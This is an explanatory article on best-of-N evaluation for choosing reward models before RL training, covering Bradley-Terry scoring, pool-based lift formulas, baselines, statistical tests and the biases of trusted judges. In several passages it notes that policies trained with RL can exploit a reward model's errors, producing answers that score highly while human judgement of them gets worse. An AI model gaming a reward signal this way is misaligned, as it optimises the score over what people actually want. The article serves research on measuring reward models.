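# Best-of-N evaluation of reward models: using a trusted judge and one's own prompts to predict the results of reinforcement learning

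## What is a reward model, and what does best-of-N evaluation test?

Best-of-N evaluation is a way to compare reward models before using one to train a language model. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for better answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model generates answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An RL run involves far more answers than people could grade, so the reward model grades them instead. When the reward model is trained on human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

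A reward model can be wrong, and an RL run is an expensive way to find out. Best-of-N evaluation is much cheaper. The developer samples N answers to each of her own prompts from the model she plans to train, and for each prompt she keeps the answer that each candidate reward model scores highest. A judge she trusts then assesses how much better the kept answers are than the model's ordinary ones.

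### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one on its own. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to read Reddit posts and choose the better of two summaries of each. The researchers then took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained the model to predict people's choices.

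The link between a number for each answer and a choice between two answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use it in its standard form, where r(A) is the score of answer A:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The predicted chance that a person picks A is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, pushing about 2.7 times as hard. Repeating this over tens of thousands of pairs fits the scores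 to the labels. The result is a Bradley-Terry reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as the most common kind.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that if people supply only comparisons, it is not clear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. The labels also contain a good deal of noise, and a reward model that matched every label would be fitting that noise too. In the summarisation project, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

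### How RL uses the score

In RL, the model that writes the answers is called the policy. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy accordingly. The algorithm is usually a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of answers that received more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that received less. Both of the early OpenAI projects discussed here used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much any single update can change the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

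A policy that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R = r(answer) − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the policy in training gives to the answer, p_start is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The final policies in the summarisation project used a β of 0.05, so an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 points. The average of that logarithm over the new policy's answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering and to keep its answers close to the kind that the reward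 model was trained on. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't rule it out. When the team weakened it far enough, the summaries got worse by human judgement while the predicted preference stayed high.

### Picking a winner and ranking pairs

Best-of-N, also known as rejection sampling, uses the same score without any training. It samples N answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The best-of-N lift is how much better the kept answers are than single random answers from the same policy, averaged over many prompts. A trusted judge other than the reward model under test decides how good the answers are. The judge can be people, a strong language model, or an automatic check such as running a program's tests. The lift is a difference in marks if the judge marks each answer, or a win rate if the judge compares the kept answer with a single random one,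 where 50% means no gain. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes the win-rate form, in which both answers are commonly drawn independently from the same model.

Public tests of reward models have more often reported pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the reference labels. Ranking pairs is close to what the model learned to do, but pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the model picks good answers, as one invented prompt with four answers shows. The judge's marks are out of 10.

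| Answer | Judge's mark | Score from reward model X | Score from reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| B | 7 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| C | 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 2 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

Four answers make six pairs. Reward model X orders four of the pairs correctly, and its only mistakes are ranking C above A and B. Reward model Y correctly orders only the three pairs that include A, and reverses the other three. X therefore has the higher pairwise accuracy, 67% to Y's 50%. But X picks answer C, which has a mark of 5, while a random answer from this set would average 5.75, so X's lift is −0.75. Y picks A and has a lift of 3.25, the highest that any reward model could get from these answers.

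The gap can grow with the number of answers. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and a reward model that ranks fifteen of the answers perfectly but puts the worst one on top gets 105 of those pairs right. Its pairwise accuracy is 87.5%, yet it picks the worst answer. This matters for RL because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the policy can learn to repeat a mistake at the top of the ranking. A mistake between two mediocre answers probably does less harm, but pairwise accuracy counts both mistakes equally. It also gives the same weight to confusing a 9 with a 7 as to confusing a 9 with a 2.

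Real reward models usually fail in less contrived ways. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on prompts that each come with four answers in different styles and call for exactly one of them. It reports both pairwise accuracy and best-of-4 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer scores above all three others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model, ranked 69.97% of the pairs correctly but picked the right answer only 49.16% of the time, where chance would give 50% and 25%. If its errors were independent, it would have picked the right answer on about 34% of prompts, so the errors must cluster on the harder ones. The two measures put the eleven models in the main results in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used as reward models with different scoring methods, are three points apart on pairwise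 accuracy (61.30% and 58.23%) but almost level on best-of-4 accuracy (37.16% and 36.84%). Pairwise accuracy is therefore a useful guide to best-of-4 accuracy, but a poor basis for choosing between reward models that are already close, which is the choice a developer tends to face.

### Several candidates, one affordable run

Suppose a developer has five candidate reward models and the budget for one RL run. She downloaded some of the models and trained the others herself on different data.

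The most direct way to choose a reward model would be to run RL with each candidate and compare the finished policies. Stiennon and colleagues report that training their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with RL took about 320 GPU-days, so five such runs would take around 1,600, before any tuning. Tuning is hard to avoid, because a good reward model with a badly chosen learning rate or KL penalty can produce a worse policy than a weaker reward model that happens to have good settings. To study how well a benchmark predicts later use, Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by best-of-16 but ran PPO with only 17.

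At the other extreme, she could take the top model from a public leaderboard without running any tests herself. But the leaderboard uses different prompts from hers, and its answers come from other models. Malik and colleagues warn, based on their own PPO runs, that choosing the highest scorer does not ensure a good policy after RL. The summarisation project had already shown how much a reward model's accuracy can depend on who wrote the answers. Its larger reward model agreed with the labelers on 70.8% of pairs when a small supervised model had written both summaries, and on 62.3% when the policy after RL had written them. Some of that drop comes from the pairs being closer, since the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 68.6% to 60.4%, but accuracy on one set of answers would still have been a misleading forecast of accuracy on the other.

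Best-of-N on her own prompts lies between these in cost and directness. It tests all five candidate reward models on the same set of sampled answers, using her prompts, the policy she intends to train and a judge she chooses. It doesn't train the policy, so each reward model only has to rank answers that the policy would already write. RL changes the policy, which will then produce answers of a kind it seldom or never wrote before. The case for the method depends on whether the candidates keep the same order after RL, which is an empirical question.

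### Where the practice came from

Both main uses of best-of-N already appear in the work of Stiennon and colleagues. They first treated it as a simple alternative to RL, in which they sampled N summaries, scored them and kept the best. They describe the result as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training", and they added samples from such policies to the comparisons they used to train later reward models.

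The other use, which appears in an appendix, is the direct forerunner of best-of-N evaluation. They argue that a natural way to assess any automatic measure of quality is to optimise against it and see whether people like the result. They did this for three of their reward models and for ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. For each measure, they kept the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries and had people judge it. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Best-of-N suited this comparison because it depends only on the order of the scores, and ROUGE and the reward models have quite different scales. In RL, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on training as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth, so a fair comparison would need a separately tuned penalty for each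 measure.

A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and used best-of-N in the finished system. They had one reward model of each size and were not comparing rival reward models, but they did run best-of-N and RL against the same one. Both methods started from a model already fine-tuned to imitate people doing the task. People preferred the best of 64 answers from this starting model to a single one of its answers 68% of the time. They preferred the RL-trained model's answers to the starting model's only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: 64 attempts at a question let the system visit many more websites, RL needs careful tuning, and the reward model had trained mostly on answers from imitation-trained models and from best-of-N, so it may have been easier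 for RL to exploit. Any of these would make the gain from best-of-N a bad estimate of the gain from RL, even if best-of-N ranked reward models perfectly.

Human comparisons were slow and costly, so the WebGPT team also trained a second "validation" reward model on separate data and used it to score the answers the first one picked. These scores predicted human preference well when the first model picked from up to 64 samples. The team expected the scores to become too high with more samples, as the picks began to exploit the second model's errors too. They considered the scores a good predictor only when nobody had used RL against the first model.

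## How is the best-of-N lift calculated?

WebGPT's validation model could mark answers at almost no cost, so Nakano and colleagues could go beyond one pick per question. They marked a whole pool of answers to each question and worked out from it how good the average pick would be. Their method suits any judge that gives marks, and it extends easily from one reward model to several:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts of the kind the RL run will use.
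2. For each prompt, sample M answers from the policy that is to go into RL, and store them. These answers are the candidate pool.
3. Score every answer in every pool with every candidate reward model.
4. Have the trusted judge mark the answers without seeing those scores.
5. For each prompt and each reward model, calculate the average mark of the answer the reward model would pick out of N. Subtract the average mark of the whole pool.
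6. Average over the prompts. The result is the best-of-N lift.
7. Compare the reward models prompt by prompt.

All the reward models should pick answers from the same pools. Some pools happen to contain an excellent answer, so if each reward model had its own pools, the difference between their results would be partly due to luck.

### One pool, every value of N

Most of the calculation is in step 5. Nakano and colleagues sample one pool of more than N answers, then average the mark of the highest-scoring answer over every possible set of N answers from the pool. Each set is a fair sample from the policy, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the best-of-N mark, meaning that it doesn't tend to be too high or too low, whatever the size of the pool. A simpler method is to sample N new answers for each estimate and mark only the one with the highest score, but they call this wasteful because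 those answers don't help with any other value of N.

There can be a great many sets. A pool of 64 answers contains about 490 trillion sets of 16. Fortunately nobody has to go through them. Sort the pool by the reward model's score, lowest first, and number the answers from 1 to M. The reward model picks answer i from a set only if the set contains i and the other N − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 below it. There are C(i−1, N−1) sets like that, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and C(M, N) sets altogether. So

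expected mark at N = sum over i from N to M of [C(i−1, N−1) / C(M, N)] × J(i)

where J(i) is the judge's mark for answer i. The sum can start at N because an answer with fewer than N − 1 others below it never wins.

In an invented example, the judge gives the four answers in a pool marks of 3, 5, 8 and 6, listed in order of the reward model's score. The table shows the share of sets that each answer wins.

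| Answer, lowest score first | Judge's mark | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Expected mark | | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The lift is 1.0 at N = 2 and N = 3, and 0.5 at N = 4. It rises at first because the reward model scores the two weak answers correctly, so the 3 is never chosen once there are two answers to choose from. It falls later because the reward model makes one mistake, scoring the 6 above the 8. The 8 is still chosen in a third of the sets at N = 2, since the 6 is often absent, but at N = 4 the 6 is always present, so it is always chosen. A reward model that recognises bad answers but can't choose well among good ones tends to produce this kind of curve.

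*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* reports a real example from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test prompts. An openly available reward model, OASST-RM-2.1, picked the answers. As N increased, the average score it gave its picks rose, but the share of picks that were correct peaked and then fell.

The top-scored answer has a weight of N/M, which is a reason to make the pool several times larger than N. With 64 answers and N = 16, the top answer has a quarter of the weight and the top eight together have 91%. With 16 answers and N = 16, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single answer, so it is noisier, though still unbiased.

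The formula requires a fixed score for every answer. Some selectors compare answers with one another, so their choice can depend on which answers are in the set. In that case, the practical alternative is to estimate the result from random subsets. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which tests both scoring and comparing selectors on pools of 16 proofs, estimates its curves this way because evaluating every subset would take too much computation.

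### Reference points

A lift of 1.0 means little on its own, so it helps to compare it with what some very simple rules would have achieved on the same prompts. Most of these rules need no further judging once the judge has scored the pool.

The lift is measured from the pool's average mark, which is the expected mark of a random pick. This is a low baseline, because the greedy answer, which the policy gives when it takes the most likely next token at every step instead of sampling, is often better than a sampled one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten language-model judges as selectors on maths, programming and instruction-following tasks. Each pool held the greedy answer and nine sampled ones. On a scale where the greedy answer is 0 and a perfect selector is 1, a random pick averaged −0.193. All ten judges beat the random pick, but four did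 worse than the greedy answer.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to put best-of-N into a product should compare it with the greedy answer, which she would otherwise serve. For choosing a reward model for RL, the random pick seems the better baseline, because RL also starts from sampled answers.

It is also worth calculating the lift from always picking the longest answer in each pool, and from always picking the shortest. If picking the longest gives nearly the same lift as a reward model, the reward model may have learned little besides length, or the judge may overrate long answers. Shorter answers can also be the better ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models and language-model judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and included a naive rule that prefers the longer answer.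 On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, this rule was right on only 31% of pairs. Preferring the shorter answer would have been right on about 69%, more than all but one of the models compared.

Problems with a single final answer also allow a majority vote, which picks the answer that most responses in the pool share. Zhou and colleagues found that none of their ten judges reliably beat the majority vote on two maths datasets.

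The perfect selector, which always picks the answer with the judge's highest mark, sets the upper limit. Its curve comes from the same formula, with the answers sorted by the judge's own marks. In the four-answer example, it gets 5.5, 6.83, 7.5 and 8 for N = 1 to 4. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* plots this limit using human marks for the model o3's proofs of 29 problems. The best automatic evaluator, an ensemble that gave fine-grained marks, stayed close to the limit from 1 to 16 proofs. Evaluators that gave only a right-or-wrong verdict did much worse.

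### The normalised lift

Dividing the lift by the perfect selector's lift gives the share of the possible gain that the reward model achieved:

normalised lift = (mark of the reward model's picks − pool average) / (mark of the perfect selector's picks − pool average)

In the example, the normalised lift is 75% at N = 2 (1.0 out of a possible 1.33), 50% at N = 3 (1.0 out of 2.0) and 20% at N = 4 (0.5 out of 2.5). The raw lift is the same at N = 2 and N = 3, but the maximum possible lift is higher at N = 3. Normalised lifts at different N therefore aren't comparable. A noisy judge also raises the maximum, because the perfect selector always picks the highest score, even when that score is too high by chance.

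The gain and the possible gain should each be averaged over all prompts before one is divided by the other. Suppose a reward model gains 0.1 out of a possible 0.1 on one prompt, and nothing out of a possible 4 on another. Averaging the two percentages gives 50%. Dividing the total gain by the total possible gain gives 2.4%, which is fairer because the reward model missed nearly all of the possible gain. The percentage for a single prompt is also undefined when all answers have the same mark, because it is zero divided by zero. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating their version from averages over each dataset.

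The lift also depends on which baseline counts as zero. The best conventional reward model tested scored 0.113 on a scale where the greedy answer is zero and the perfect selector is one. With the random pick as zero, it would score roughly 0.26. Both figures are legitimate, but confusing them produces an error of more than a factor of two.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) leaves out the ceiling and compares lifts directly. Its experiment samples eight answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and uses two larger reward models as judges. Each result is the difference between two trained reward models' lifts over a random pick, as a percentage of the weaker model's lift. Dividing by that lift removes the judge's scale, which is useful when the judge is itself a reward model with arbitrary units. The percentage becomes erratic when the weaker model's lift is close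 to zero, because a trivial difference can then look like an improvement of several hundred per cent.

The hit rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model finds the best answer, is another possible summary, but it can disagree with the lift. *Reward Engine* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, compares choosing among several versions of a piece of work by reward with always taking the revised version. On one benchmark, choosing by reward found a best version in 183 of 312 rounds, while always taking the revision did so in 206. But the versions chosen by reward fell short of the best by 3.63 points on average, compared with 4.13 for the revisions. Choosing by reward missed more often, but its misses were smaller. The lift accounts for the size of a miss, and I see no good reason to prefer a measure that doesn't.

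### Average marks and win rates

When the judge compares answers instead of marking them, the lift is a win rate against random answers from the same policy. If the selector chooses from N answers and the opponent is one more, each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. A perfect selector loses only when the opponent is best, so it wins with probability N/(N+1), which is 80% at N = 4, 94.1% at N = 16 and 98.5% at N = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that no best-of-N policy can exceed this win rate against the policy it samples from. WebGPT's 68% at N = 64 was therefore about 37% of the gain over 50% that was possible in principle (18 points out of 48.5), though people disagree too much for any selector to get near 98.5%.

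The selected answer has to be compared with a fresh sample. If the comparison answer is drawn from the same N answers, it will sometimes be the selected answer itself, and counting that as half a win raises a perfect selector's win rate to 1 − 1/(2N), or 87.5% at N = 4.

The same fraction can be used to check the code. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) grades each pick by its rank in a pool of 960 scores, divided by 961, and shows that without ties the best-of-N average is exactly N/(N+1) for a pool of any size. A developer can run her program on these ranks instead of the judge's marks, and any result other than N/(N+1) means the program has a bug.

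Average marks and win rates can rank two reward models in opposite orders. Suppose one reward model's picks are half a mark better than the random answer on 70% of prompts and half a mark worse on the other 30%. Its win rate is 70% and its lift is 0.2. A second model's picks are six marks better on 10% of prompts, where it avoids a disastrous answer, and equally good on the rest. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate is 55%, but its lift is 0.6. Average marks are the better measure for a developer who worries mainly about rare bad answers. Win rates are safer when the judge's marks don't have a consistent meaning, for instance when a 7 on one prompt is worth about as much as a 9 on another.

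When the judge is a Bradley-Terry reward model, a score difference can be converted into a preference rate. For example, a difference of 0.75 between two scores corresponds to a 68% preference for the higher-scoring response. The conversion is exact for a single pair of responses but only approximate for an average over many prompts.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* points out that the opponent need not come from the starting policy. It could be the model that a company already has in service. In that case, the ceiling of N/(N+1) no longer applies, and a 50% win rate no longer means that the reward model contributed nothing.

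### Ties

A language model that rates answers from 1 to 5 very often gives different answers the same score, which a conventional reward model rarely does. Zhou and colleagues found that some judges gave all ten answers in a pool the same high rating, and that the outcome could then range from very poor to nearly perfect depending on which tied answer one took. They report the worst, average and best cases. If three answers share the top rating and two of them are correct, the prompt's scores in these cases are 0, 2/3 and 1.

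For the lift, averaging over the tied answers is the natural choice, since random tie-breaking would give the same result in the long run. Malik and colleagues do much the same when they test language models that rate answers. If the right answer shares the top rating with one other, the model gets half a point. Leaving ties to the software is risky because many programs return the first of several equal maxima. If the greedy answer comes first in the file, a judge that gives every answer the same score will look as good as greedy decoding.

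Tied answers require a small change to the pool formula. For a group of tied answers, let L be the number of answers in the pool that score lower and E the number that score lower or the same. The group's combined weight is (C(E, N) − C(L, N)) / C(M, N), which *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses for repeated copies of one answer. The group's contribution to the expected mark is this weight times the group's average mark. If the reward model had given the same score to the answers marked 8 and 6 in the example, the expected mark at N = 4 would be 7.0 instead of 6.0.

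The judge can also declare ties, which WebGPT counted as half a win for each side in its human comparisons. Frequent ties lower the maximum win rate. If the judge only marks answers right or wrong and half of the policy's answers are right, a perfect selector with N = 4 has a win rate of about 72%, compared with 80% without ties.

### Choosing N and the sampling temperature

Researchers have chosen different values of N. The experiment in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* used 8, Malik and colleagues used 16, and WebGPT used up to 64. Frick and colleagues used 32 because they wanted enough answers that some would exploit the reward model's weaknesses, while keeping the computation manageable. They also argue that choosing the best of 32 shifts the answers about as far as PPO does.

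A small N mostly tests whether a reward model can reject poor answers, and a large N tests the very top of its ranking. Two reward models can swap ranks as N grows, so plotting the whole curve is better than reporting one point. Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers: its highest point, its value at N = 32, and the average squared gap between the mark of the chosen answer and the best mark available. The value at 32 shows later declines that the highest point misses, and many reward models did decline on MBPP Plus.

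Before seeing the results, the developer should decide which N she will base her choice on. If she instead searches the results for the N at which a favoured candidate does best, she will pick up lucky fluctuations as well as real gains.

The sampling temperature controls how varied the policy's answers are. At a low temperature, the policy nearly always picks the most likely tokens, so the pool fills up with close copies of one answer. A higher temperature gives a selector more variety to choose from, but the average answer may get worse. Nakano and colleagues used 0.8, chosen with the help of human evaluations, and Zhou and colleagues used 1.0. Lifts measured at different temperatures aren't comparable, because temperature changes both the pool's average score and the best score a selector could reach. For predicting RL, the sensible default is the temperature the RL run will use to generate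 its answers.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

With a few hundred prompts, two equally good reward models will almost never have exactly the same lift. A confidence interval helps to tell a real difference from chance. The prompt is the right unit for calculating it, because the 490 trillion sets in a pool of 64 all reuse the same 64 answers to one prompt and so aren't independent observations.

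The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate a confidence interval for the lift. If the developer has 400 prompts, she draws 400 from them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps its own pool, scores and marks. She recalculates the lift and repeats this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. If the prompts come in groups, such as twenty variations on one template, she should draw whole groups.

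To compare two reward models, a researcher should resample the per-prompt differences in lift rather than check whether the models' separate intervals overlap. Suppose the lifts are 0.80 and 0.65, and the lift on single prompts has a standard deviation of 2 for both models. With 400 prompts, each interval is about ±0.20, so the two overlap heavily. But both models picked from the same pools, and they will often have chosen the same answer or done well on the same prompts. If the per-prompt difference has a standard deviation of 1, the interval for the mean difference runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, which excludes zero.

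In *Reward Engine*, choosing by reward beat always taking the revision by 1.11 points on one benchmark (95% interval −0.34 to 2.75) and by 0.50 points on the other (−1.01 to 2.21). Both intervals include zero, and the paper concludes that neither result establishes an advantage.

When several candidates are compared, the highest measured lift is likely to be partly due to chance. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* addresses a similar problem in choosing among many values of N. It measures each N by its gain over N = 1 on the same prompts and widens the confidence intervals so that they all hold at once with the stated confidence. If the lower end of every widened interval is below zero, its cautious rule is to stay with N = 1. The same approach would work for five reward models, with the developer's current choice as the baseline instead of N = 1.

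### Pools need good and bad answers

If every answer in a pool has the same mark, every reward model has a lift of zero on that pool. When the judge only marks answers right or wrong, and the policy is right with probability p, a perfect selector has a lift of 1 − (1 − p)^N − p. At N = 16, this is 71 percentage points for a policy that is right 10% of the time, 50 points at 50%, 10 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. With at most one point to gain at 99%, a few hundred prompts won't reveal the differences between candidate reward models.

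When Malik and colleagues set up their best-of-16 tests, they first generated the answers with stronger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct. Too many of the sixteen answers were correct, so the reward models had little to distinguish. Results on different tasks also stopped correlating with one another, which suggests that they had become mostly noise. The team therefore used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a weaker model from an earlier stage of training, whose answers varied more in quality.

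That was a reasonable decision for a general comparison of reward models, but it is less suitable for a developer training a particular policy, because the weaker model may not make the same mistakes as her policy. She can usually get more variety by choosing harder prompts from her own range without changing the policy.

Another option is to filter the prompts. Frick and colleagues dropped every prompt on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, since the choice of answer made no difference there. These prompts add nothing to the lift of any reward model or of the perfect selector, so dropping them raises the raw lift but doesn't change the order of the candidates or the normalised lift. In most cases, Frick and colleagues also dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly because a lone correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky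 guess with nonsensical reasoning. This second filter can change the order of the candidates, because a reward model that is unusually good at finding the only correct answer among the 32 would get no credit for it.

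## Who can be the trusted judge, and what do its errors do?

The lift measures improvement by the judge's standard, so the same reward model can have a large lift with one judge and none with another. A developer can choose from four kinds of judge.

| Judge | What its marks can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| People | Which answer these people prefer | Whether other people would agree; mistakes that readers miss |
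| Strong language model | How thousands of answers fare against written instructions | Whether people would give the same verdicts |
| Automatic check | Whether the final answer is right, or a program passes its tests | How the policy got there; any quality without a check |
| Larger reward model | Which answer another trained scorer prefers | Whether people share that preference |

People are the natural judge for a product that has to please people, but they often disagree. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked three language-processing researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The study excluded one researcher under quality rules set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict (a win for either answer, or a tie) on only 66.5% of the pairs. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on executive decisions,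 warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that extending such a study to newer models becomes impractical once the organisation loses access to its experts. Frick and colleagues made their benchmark less dependent on individual taste by using votes from 6,120 people.

An automatic check gives the same result every time, but it can only be used where someone can write a program for it. One part of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues tests whether answers obey instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". A program can verify that, but it can't measure the answer's overall quality. They therefore took all four answers to each prompt from the same model, to keep their quality similar, and dropped constraints that tended to ruin the writing. A best-of-N pool also comes from a single model, but a reward model that picks a clumsy answer will still get full credit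 if the answer obeys the instruction.

A larger reward model gives fine-grained scores at very little cost. It suits research on methods, where the experimenter can treat its scores as the truth, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* did with two such judges. But a developer with human users still needs to know whether the larger model agrees with them.

### How well do language models agree with people?

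*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish language models as judges. It notes that comparing answers in pairs takes many comparisons when there are many answers. Scoring them one at a time, it adds, may miss small differences and give unstable results if the judge model changes. Strong judges in that study agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which reviews later evidence, reports that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters.

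*GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of social reasoning, compared three judges with experts who had scored 100 answers blind. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.68 for Gemini-3-pro. Even the highest correlation leaves about 40% of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained, and with only 100 answers the differences between the judges could be chance. Awuni and colleagues got a weaker result from a panel of four open-weight judges. On the pairs where the two researchers agreed, the panel matched their verdict 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42.1% of the time. Those judges came from older model families, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the result is probably a poor guide to the best current judges, but it is a reason for caution about using a small local model to save money.

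A judge's accuracy depends on its prompt as well as the model. On the maths pairs in the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, Claude 3.5 chose the correct answer over the incorrect one 86% of the time with one published judging prompt and 63% with another. On programming problems, it was close to chance with both. A developer should therefore validate the combination of model, prompt and task, and validate it again if any of them changes.

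A judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with the ratings of a human panel. Agreement between two different models is somewhat better evidence, but they can disagree on many items. When Malik and colleagues built the factual part of their benchmark, they discarded about 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about which answer was accurate.

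Agreement with people isn't the same as accuracy either, because people make mistakes. Researchers in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each of them was right with probability 0.84 and their errors were independent, they would agree at that rate (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A perfect judge would then agree with any one of them on only 84% of comparisons. Agreement of 80% with a single person can therefore be close to the practical maximum, which is a reason to collect several human verdicts on each item used for validation.

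### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose the judge compares a reward model's pick with a random answer and is right with probability a, whichever reward model made the pick. If the pick is truly better on a share w of prompts, the judge will report

observed win rate = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w) = 1/2 + (2a − 1) × (w − 1/2)

If the judge picks the better response with probability a, the measured margin over 50% is the true margin multiplied by 2a − 1. With a = 0.8 the factor is 0.6, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and a true 55% appears as 53%. The better reward model still comes out ahead, but the difference is harder to detect. The number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of about 1/(2a − 1)², which is 2.8 here. At a true win rate of 60%, a perfect judge needs about 95 comparisons before the 95% confidence interval excludes 50%, while this judge needs about 265. At a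 = 0.7 the margin is multiplied by 0.4, and the judge needs more than six times as many comparisons as a perfect one.

More judgments can therefore make up for purely random error. Average scores are even more robust, because errors that average zero on every answer add noise to the lift without shrinking it. Asking the same language model again can reduce errors that vary between runs, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

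A careful developer can turn a judge's preference for one position into random error. Awuni and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Random verdicts would change in only half of them, so noise alone can't explain the figure. The judges favoured the answer they saw first, which won 77.8% of the time. A developer who always put the reward model's pick first would therefore see a high win rate for every candidate, even a useless one. Randomising the order removes this advantage but makes the comparison noisier. The developer can also run both orders and count a split verdict as a tie, although Awuni and colleagues point out that this discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Marking each answer separately, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* does, avoids the order effect.

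### Shared tastes can reverse the ranking

The calculation above assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every reward model's picks. If the judge shares a bias with one of the reward models, that assumption fails, and the ranking can reverse.

The simplest case is a judge that favors longer answers. Suppose reward model P's picks are truly 0.6 marks better than random answers and about equally long, while reward model Q's picks are 0.4 marks better and 200 words longer. If the judge adds 0.2 marks for every 100 extra words, regardless of content, the measured lift will be 0.6 for P and 0.8 for Q, so Q will wrongly rank first. More prompts won't help, because they only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong difference. The longest-answer baseline can show that length affects the result, but only a judge without the bias can tell whether the longer answers deserve their marks.

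The source of the training labels can create the same problem. One of the two preference datasets that Malik and colleagues used to train reward models contains about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. A reward model trained on those pairs learns to predict GPT-4o's preferences. If GPT-4o were the judge, that reward model would have an advantage over one trained on human labels, even if users noticed no difference. A larger reward model trained on the same pairs would be an equally unsuitable judge.

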